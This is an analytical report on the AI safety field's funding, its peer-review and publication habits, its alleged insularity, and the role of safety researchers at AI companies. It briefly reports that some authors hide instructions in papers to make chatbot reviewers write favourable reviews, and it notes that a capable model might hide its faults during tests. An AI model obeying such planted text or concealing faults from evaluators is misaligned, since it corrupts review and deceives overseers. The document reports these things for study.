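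| Funder | 2025, $ million | Number of grants, 2025 | Average grant | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | $1.8 million | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | not known | – | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | – | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | not known | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 89 | $390,000 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | – | 20 |
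| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 27 | $370,000 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | not known | – | not known |
| Manifund | 6 | 234 | $26,000 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | – | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | not known | – | not known |
| Total | 554 | | | 1,780 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and would supply 56 per cent in 2026. Both percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. The $400 million includes only grants that Coefficient Giving has made public. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion will go to AI safety.

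The $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving may also be too high. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare. Berger hopes its AI giving will grow a lot in 2026 but warns that it may not, because he would rather have staff spend time creating organisations that can use more money later. If its AI giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, its share would fall to about a third.

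A funder that provides half or more of a field's money has great influence even if it never tells anyone what to do. Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2025 that many organisations in the field got roughly 80 per cent of their budget from Good Ventures. He also listed what it had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups linked to the LessWrong community, such as MIRI. Good Ventures may have been right in each case, but few other donors could replace it. As a private foundation, it also cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient Giving has asked for more independent donors, and estimates that the AI safety projects it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as those that only just qualify for Good Ventures funding.

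Coefficient Giving also funds much of the work that brings people into the field. Its field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya, who works on the team, and its largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. That is nearly as much as the $157 million Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research. If it decided to give less to AI safety, fellowships and the organisations that hire their graduates could lose funding in the same year.

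### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one large donor without warning. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund. It gave large sums quickly to AI safety and other causes, and people left jobs to start new organisations. FTX went bankrupt that November, the grants stopped, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Recipients also had to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators demand the return of money it paid out before it failed.

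The AI Safety Field Building Hub, a small programme funded mainly by the FTX Future Fund, opened in July 2022 to interest machine-learning researchers in AI safety. Its founder had already interviewed 97 of them. About six months after the interviews, 82 answered a follow-up; 42 of them said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new in their work as a result. The Hub published most of the transcripts and tried out a five-hour reading survey on 28 more researchers. It closed after six months, when the FTX money was running out, and its founder planned a break of two to five months while looking for new funders.

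The Hub had problems besides FTX. Its founder had failed to take on projects others suggested or to mentor newcomers, found the work draining, and thought the survey's results were too weak to justify expanding the Hub. But FTX's collapse ended any plan to grow, just when the Hub had learned what to change.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people were in a similar position. One later guess is that hundreds had made hard-to-reverse career decisions that made sense only with FTX's money. They then competed for roughly as much funding as had existed before FTX, so the remaining funders could be choosier. The field survived largely because its biggest donor, Good Ventures, was unaffected. If Good Ventures had failed instead, far more organisations would probably have closed.

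### From scarce money to scarce grantmakers

By 2025 the large funders had more money than their staff could responsibly give away. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators late that year and made over 200 grants in 2025, more than one a week per investigator. Longview had six AI grantmakers. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluated AI safety grants. Tyler John, who used to work at one of these funders, remembers proposals that were probably good enough but waited too long or were rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

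The best evidence that staffing limited grantmaking comes from Coefficient Giving. Its technical safety team tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Hazell judged that the average dollar did about as much good as before. If the $46 million had already covered every worthwhile project, the extra money should have gone to visibly worse ones.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Coefficient Giving was assessing its own grants, most of them too recent to have produced much. Other things also changed. It published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process so that staff could move faster. It also found that more capable models had made safety experiments easier.

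Hiring more grantmakers is difficult because AI companies also want people who can judge research. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year on a company's safety team and think the work there would do as much good as grantmaking. Giving many people small budgets, as Manifund does, requires fewer central staff. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving in 2025, but with less than a fiftieth of the money, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work for large grants.

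Some groups are still short of money. Those that lobby for AI regulation can't get much from Good Ventures, and many research or training charities could use more money. The shortage of grantmakers mainly limits how fast the richest donors can increase their giving, and these donors will soon have much more to give.

### Fortunes made from AI

The new money comes from shares in the companies whose products the field studies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in the spring of 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

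Only part of this will go to AI safety. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion over the next year, and $25 billion in the longer run on curing diseases and on what he calls AI resilience. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models. When he wrote, it was finalising its first grants, worth over $130 million. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the Foundation also announced $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations.

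Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the three parts of Anthropic's giving in detail.

| Source of money | Approximate value | Who decides | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at the price on 23 November | Anthropic, which owns the fund outright | No timetable yet |
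| Staff pledges, matched by the company | $23 billion from staff and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share | Individual employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the initial price of $83 | The seven founders | Up to a year after the listing for most shares |

The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients. The founders already have some cash, since they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, the shares brought in nearly $2 billion. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives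 have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

Much of the money will also go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic suggests in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its fund might make large donations to traditional charities or direct payments to particular groups of people, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. It intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company. Staff can give to any charity, and groups working on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for a share.

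If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, AI safety would receive $560 million a year from them, about as much as all the funders in the first table gave in 2025.

### Whether the field should take it

Critics of this money worry most about work that would hurt the donors. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, Anthropic's shares would probably lose value, so donors who still hold them would make themselves poorer by funding a group that successfully campaigned for this. The Public Benefit Fund has the same conflict of interest, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company's shares to it each time the company's value rises by half. Studies of medical research have found that results tend to favour the sponsor's product, even when nobody has falsified anything.

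The donors' sincere beliefs could have a similar effect. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly think that a careful company should build advanced AI and that technical research can make it safe, so they will find technical projects more convincing than campaigns against the whole industry. Researchers who need grants will notice, and some will choose their topics and soften their public criticism to suit the donors. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because it would leave no evidence of a corrupt decision.

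Money from AI also funds opposition to regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI development. OpenAI says they gave it in a personal capacity. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That sum is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole field in 2025. The donation also shows that an AI company will fund campaigns to regulate its own industry, at least when it supports the rules.

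One reason to accept the money is its scale, but its diversity may matter more. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, so thousands of people will choose for themselves what to fund, and some can pay for political work personally. The founders and some employees have long had ties to effective altruism and were interested in AI risk before AI made them rich. The field's current funding isn't free of the conflict of interest either. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to KSL he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

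The objections are strongest where a company keeps control of the money. Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum runs the AI Safety Fund, so an evaluator that depended on either would have good reason to avoid offending the companies it tests. The objections are much weaker when the donor is an employee who has sold her shares and lets an independent adviser choose the grants. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it has the formal power to restrain OpenAI but depends on OpenAI's value for nearly everything it gives. It would be sensible for evaluators and campaign groups to refuse money that a company controls and to limit how much they take from current shareholders. Researchers whose findings don't affect any company's sales could be less strict about funding.

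Having thousands of donors doesn't remove the risk that FTX's collapse exposed, because their wealth depends on one share price until they sell. Anthropic is a listed company with real revenue, and nothing suggests a fraud like FTX's. Still, its shares fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November, which reduced the value of the founders' pledges from about $150 billion to $118 billion in three trading days. Charities that hire staff because of these pledges before the shares are sold would take much the same risk as those that expanded on FTX's promises in 2022.

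## How the field judges its own research

Grantmakers, mentors and employers have to decide whose research is good. In most sciences, journal editors give them some help by asking other specialists to check papers before publication. AI safety researchers put only part of their work through such checks. They publish much of the rest on internet forums, in company reports or as preprints, which are papers posted online before reviewers have approved them.

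### Routes to publication

| Route | Who checks the work | What they look for | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Any reader, after publication | Whether the argument persuades them | Hours or days |
| Preprint | Moderators of the website | Whether it is a scholarly paper on a suitable subject | Days |
| Company report | Colleagues, then legal, policy and communications staff | Technical quality and risk to the company | Up to the company |
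| Workshop paper | A few volunteers | Whether it is relevant and sound enough to discuss | Weeks |
| Conference paper | Usually three or four anonymous researchers | Originality, method and evidence | Three months or more |

On LessWrong, a researcher can post an idea and get detailed objections the same day. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment is not enough, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on Transformer, a news site funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. The admission rule probably keeps the discussion knowledgeable, but it makes a researcher's standing depend on the approval of one community.

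Many researchers avoid publishing at conferences because it takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected other reasons in 2023. Safety researchers outside universities told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first of the reasons Krueger heard is the most worrying, because colleagues who share an author's assumptions are the least likely to question them.

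Conference review also has serious problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use a chatbot to write their reviews. In response, some authors hide instructions in their papers that tell the chatbot to write a favourable review. ICML has condemned reviewers' use of chatbots in this way and banned the hidden instructions. *Beyond Detection* (2026) analysed 448 posts about AI in peer review, and 46 of them discussed hidden instructions and similar tactics. A careful comment from a specialist on a forum can be a better check than three hurried anonymous reviews. But conference organisers assign reviewers to every submission, whereas forum readers choose what they read, so a dull or difficult post may get no scrutiny.

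Companies also review their researchers' papers, both for accuracy and for how they reflect on the company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. These are anonymous recollections of one company, but any company that sells what its researchers study has the same incentive to review papers this way.

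Because the routes are so separate, people can form very different ideas of the field depending on what they read. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, left out preprints and forum posts and acknowledged that it may therefore have missed important contributions.

### Independent checks

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the usual standards of machine learning are too weak for safety research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it will not do something, even under pressure. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, but a safety claim depends on what happened in the other 0.1 per cent. A capable model might also behave well in a test only because it is hiding its faults.

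Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice. Nine discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for openness, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an attempt by an external team to make the system fail.

The sample is tiny, and Navaie, who was then proposing a new code of research practice, classified the papers alone. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. A new paper also can't cite a replication published a year later. The result therefore suggests that researchers seldom arrange an outside check before they publish, but it is weak evidence about checks made afterwards. Navaie plans to repeat the exercise with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

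### The charge that the field is closed

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, April 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the field's ways of recruiting people and judging ideas support each other. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of specialists decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team began in 2022 by looking at the grants of Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. She also interviewed people in the field. The study is descriptive and does not measure how common any belief is or compare AI safety in depth with another research community.

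The team identified four means by which the community develops and spreads its ideas:

- **Online community and career advice.** Forums introduce newcomers to the arguments, and 80,000 Hours directs them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and how likely it is to cause a disaster, make the problem seem urgent and help donors decide what to fund.
- **Research papers.** Authors often post them on forums without peer review and build on each other's work quickly.
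- **Prize competitions.** Funders pay for answers to questions they think important.

A student could learn the arguments on a forum, find a job through a careers adviser and win a prize for a first paper without having to persuade anyone outside the community. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture has fused moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand the culture before they can evaluate its claims. Ahmed said in the podcast that the community is less interdisciplinary than people suppose, because most members had studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books. She also told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that forum users had advised each other not to mention a project's links with effective altruism.

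The prizes are also evidence against the charge, because some of them rewarded disagreement. The Future Fund put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15 per cent if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate to 7 or 35 per cent. Its prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million, but after FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund would very probably never pay them. Open Philanthropy then held its own contest, which drew 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a forecasting tournament, because it wanted challenges to the views behind its grants. A completely closed community would be unlikely to do this. Still, critics could win the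 Future Fund's largest prizes only by changing the minds of the people they were criticizing.

The critics' own paper did not go through ordinary peer review either. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed each other's work. The editors told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative or too general about the people they described. The editors believed that computing conferences discourage criticism of their own community. Many AI safety researchers turned to their own forums after academics dismissed them as a fringe group. In both cases, sympathetic readers were willing to consider unpopular work, but they may have been slow to notice its faults.

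### What insiders thought had gone wrong

Some prominent people in the field share part of this criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, six thought it could communicate better, and three said it had underestimated public opinion and government policy. Not every subject came up in every interview, so the eight who didn't criticize the theoretical arguments did not necessarily approve of them. The sample was not representative. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticized MIRI.

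The complaint about theory has merit. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the early arguments were about an AI that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles. The most capable systems instead learned from huge amounts of data, much of it written by people. If one of them sought power, it might do so because it was imitating people rather than because it had worked out that power helps with almost any goal. Researchers would have to study these two causes differently.

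Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, defended MIRI's approach. He said that when MIRI did most of its theoretical research, there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. This is a good answer for general models but not for narrower ones. In 2022, researchers found that simple tricks could defeat a Go program that played better than any human. One reader of the interviews pointed out that researchers could have tried this soon after a strong open Go program appeared in 2017.

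The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. They tend to treat values as a fixed list that everybody accepts, whereas she thinks norms emerge from how people deal with each other. Ajeya Cotra criticized groups such as MIRI for keeping results secret. MIRI feared that its ideas would help companies build more capable AI, and nobody can withdraw a published idea. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a group's results.

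The interviewees agreed less about public messages. Four thought some people in the field put others off with extreme or strange views, and some of these four mentioned Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go badly. Krueger thought most people were too timid and should say plainly that AI might take over.

Bernardi blamed the field's neglect of policy on a general mistrust of governments. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people favoured technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. The reader who brought up the Go program replied that the field's early members had so little political skill that they would probably have failed at policy or made matters worse. This is plausible for the 2000s, but it doesn't explain why the field waited so long to recruit people who had the skill.

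The field's social base is still narrow. Transformer reports that safety researchers around San Francisco often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the AI companies or at other safety organisations. The founder of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from an AI company, as did several of its researchers. A small field that few others took seriously was bound to become close-knit, and people who trust each other share information faster, but they may also be reluctant to criticize each other's work in public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, which left frightened and angry people without a political outlet.

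### What conference reviewers see

The volunteer project that sorted papers from the three main machine-learning conferences also divided the 2,328 safety papers by topic.

| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understand what goes on inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
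| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand misleading inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Block harmful uses and outputs | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Find out whether models could do serious harm | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watch models for bad behaviour in use | 53 | 2% |
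| Scheming and deception | Study models that hide their aims | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of goals and decisions | 27 | 1% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Create a fault in a model on purpose in order to study it | 5 | 0.2% |
| Five other topics | Policy, groups of AI systems and others | 84 | 4% |

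Control and model organisms get far more attention inside the field than you would expect from these figures. For instance, MATS's advisers favoured control over interpretability when they rated mentors.

Rejection can't explain most of the gap, though reviewers may have turned down weak papers on control. The conferences usually accept 20 to 30 per cent of submissions. If control papers were accepted at about the same rate as others, the nine acceptances imply roughly 36 submissions in eight years, compared with about 2,600 for interpretability. If reviewers accepted control papers at half the usual rate, there would still have been only about 72 submissions.

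Part of the gap comes from how new the topics are and how the project labelled papers. Researchers only began calling this approach "control" at the end of 2023. The project gave each paper a single label, so it may have put some control papers under monitoring and some model organisms papers under scheming. But even together, these four topics account for only 101 papers, or 4 per cent. Many people who study them work at companies and non-profits, where Hobbhahn's and Krueger's reasons for not submitting apply most strongly. New topics and a choice not to submit therefore seem likelier explanations than poor quality. ICLR publishes the submissions it rejects, so somebody could test this by counting the control papers among them.

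The field's own institutions do present some of their work at conferences. The project estimates that MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. But research on models that might deceive their users gets little outside review, and it may need review more than most. A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compared studies of scheming with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They feared that people who already worry about rogue AI will read too much into a model's behaviour, especially since a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. They took the risk of rogue AI seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

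Peer review does not prevent fashions, either. Conference reviewers accepted hundreds of interpretability papers despite criticism of the work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace a model's internal workings in detail. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore the older literature and rediscover known methods.

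### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring decisions or wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and they seldom write papers with safety researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors worked in safety or both worked in ethics. The paper's figures imply that the share would be about half if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field.

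The separation is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller classified papers mainly by keywords, and 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both subjects. The figure is consistent with their separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) only if the calculation leaves out these mixed authors or assigns each of them to one side.

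Ethics researchers object that AI safety is a distraction. Money, talent and politicians' time are limited, and people are already losing jobs or their liberty because of faulty systems. Researchers can measure these harms and test remedies. If preventing extinction always comes first because the stakes are so high, people who need help now may never get it. Safety researchers answer that nobody can repair an irreversible catastrophe, so work to prevent it has to begin before there are any victims. They also find some of the ethicists' recommendations too vague to use, since an engineer can't tell from a call for justice what to change in a model.

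AI safety and AI ethics researchers can work together without giving up their own priorities. Safety researchers who study interpretability and ethics researchers who study transparency both want to know why a model produced a given answer. Safety researchers also worry that an AI system will pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want, at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. At a Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that this is also a reason to involve more people in developing AI, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

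Mistrust is another obstacle. Two of McLean's interviewees blamed safety researchers for dismissing ethicists' concerns too quickly. The reader who brought up the Go program had heard that ethicists were uncooperative when safety researchers approached them.

### Whether experiments have displaced the hardest problems

Most of the field's recent growth has been in experiments on existing models. Some researchers fear that this has drawn people away from the hardest problems, above all how to control a system that is much more capable than its overseers and may be trying to deceive them. A method that works on a model too weak to escape could fail on a stronger one, and nobody could safely test it there. Experiments also produce publishable results quickly, so young researchers who need jobs will tend to choose questions they can study on today's models. Even sound papers on those questions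 would be little help if their results don't apply to far more capable systems. Theoretical work can address systems that nobody has built, though it is slow and often fails.

Supporters of experiments reply that theory without them has a poor record. MIRI spent years on idealized agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner that no computer could run. Language models turned out to be very different, and the theorists had no experiments that could have alerted them to this. Two of McLean's interviewees argued that researchers should concentrate on the kind of AI they can already study, even if a different kind is more likely to reach human level first. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, also wanted more experiments but warned that the field could go too far in that direction.

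The disagreement depends largely on how closely future systems will resemble present ones, and how suddenly they will arrive. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can test each method on the next generation before they have to rely on it. A sudden jump would make their results unreliable when they mattered most. McLean's interviewees were divided on both points. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly like today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Four thought a very rapid transition likely, and one thought it unlikely.

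Even if the theorists are right about the problem, the growth in experiments may not have drawn many people away from theory. Most of the new conference papers come from authors with no visible link to the field's own institutions, and few of them would otherwise have worked on the theory of agents. Theory and experiments compete more directly for fellowships, where MATS's mentors increasingly ask for people who can run machine-learning experiments. Funders who think theory is neglected could reserve some places for it at little cost. The three conferences have accepted only 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, so a few dozen more theorists would make a noticeable difference.

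## Safety researchers inside the AI companies

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that train the most capable models. Three of these companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, began partly because their founders were worried about AI.

### How the companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg has said that concern about AI safety was a large part of his motivation. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel, who invested in it. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the shares. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

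OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. A month later Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and suggested Dustin Moskovitz, now the field's largest donor, as one of five people to govern the project. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But fear of Google also made the founders hurry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told his colleagues to offer recruits more money.

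Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. "We felt like safety wasn't the top priority there," one of them said in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* gives a more positive account, in which people who had worked together on GPT-3 and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" wanted to reunite for a "focused research bet" on reliable and interpretable systems. In a conversation Anthropic published, a co-founder described working together on the release of GPT-2, an early language model, as a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that prepared them for the company. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, and FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

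Field-building also supplied the AI companies with staff. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya of Coefficient Giving, describes how LessWrong, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours helped turn Neel Nanda towards AI safety when he had expected to go into finance. He worked at Anthropic before becoming a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu ran Harvard's AI safety group, and several people then persuaded him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment.

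### The charge that the field sped up AI

Critics argue that the field brought dangerous AI closer by helping to create these companies. Five of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought the existence of all three was probably bad. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* makes the case in detail, with a warning that it deliberately argues only one side.

The essay concentrates on Dario Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI. In 2017 they helped develop training on human feedback, using a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to discuss human values, so he and other safety researchers helped build larger models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use 10,000 of the most powerful chips at once, when a few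 dozen already counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to proceed more gradually. According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which the essay quotes at length, Amodei argued for building the larger model as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before less careful competitors caught up.

OpenAI then gave up part of this lead by publishing its research. In January 2020 Amodei's group released its "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Competitors could now estimate how much a larger budget would improve their models. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and attracted attention at Meta and in China. The work also brought in money. A demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 helped persuade Bill Gates, the last important doubter, to support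 Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Training with human feedback later made the models useful enough to sell.

Amodei's team thought another company would soon have scaled up language models anyway. The essay disputes this. It says that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, could not persuade its executives to back one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without a clear idea of what it would build. The essay's guess is that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

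That guess is hard to check. Google's executives were reluctant in 2020, but they might have changed their minds as chips improved and their own researchers kept asking. Still, the history is evidence that Amodei's group made a difference, because nobody else was spending on that scale. A delay of even two years could have been valuable if safety researchers had used it well. But they would have had no ChatGPT to study, and the surge of research and political interest that followed its release would presumably have come later too. For this reason, Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might have been good overall.

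The charge applies mainly to the early community's ideas, its investors and its grants, including the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, because most of the events in the essay took place between 2017 and 2020, before MATS or BlueDot existed. Asya's appendix on the possible harms of field-building mentions misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off potential allies and empowering people who make matters worse. She thinks the benefits have been much larger but does not go into the arguments about acceleration.

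### Whether a better ratio means less risk

Supporters of training programmes also argue that each added person makes more difference in safety than in capabilities, because far fewer people work on safety. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each. The capabilities workforce grows by 5 per cent and the safety workforce by 50 per cent, and the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1.

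A simple model with invented numbers helps to show what this achieves. In the model, dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, where one researcher-year is a year's work by an average researcher.

| Case | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Ratio | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
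| 500 added to each | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7 to 1 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 500 added to each, but each new capabilities recruit does the work of ten | 15,000 (equivalent) | 1,500 | 10 to 1 | 6.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 added to capabilities, 101 to safety | 11,000 | 1,101 | 9.99 to 1 | 9.1 | 10,009 |

With 500 more people on each side, researchers do 43 per cent more safety work before dangerous AI arrives. If making it safe takes 12,000 researcher-years, the programme prevents a disaster. If it takes 50,000, the field fails with or without the programme, which also leaves it about six months less before dangerous AI arrives. Doubling the number of safety researchers will also not do much to speed up some preparations, such as passing a law and setting up a regulator, which may take a government years.

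The programme in the last row has a slightly better ratio than the one in the first, although it sends almost ten people into capabilities work for each one it sends into safety. Few people would call it a success, since it brings dangerous AI forward by 11 months and adds nine researcher-years of safety work. The model also separates the two kinds of work, but a safety method that improves products, as human feedback did, should count as both.

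Someone at MATS has suggested that one new safety researcher probably offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers. In this model the figure is ten. A hundred would be plausible if extra capabilities staff achieved very little, perhaps because companies are short of chips rather than people. But that shortage might also hold back safety experiments.

Few fellows seem to take capabilities jobs. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control, 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4 per cent were working or interning on capabilities. Clay's rough estimate of the share in capabilities across nine fellowships is 4.5 per cent. However, someone at MATS reported that its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If three quarters of alumni work in safety, about 9 per cent work in capabilities, several times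 the survey's figure.

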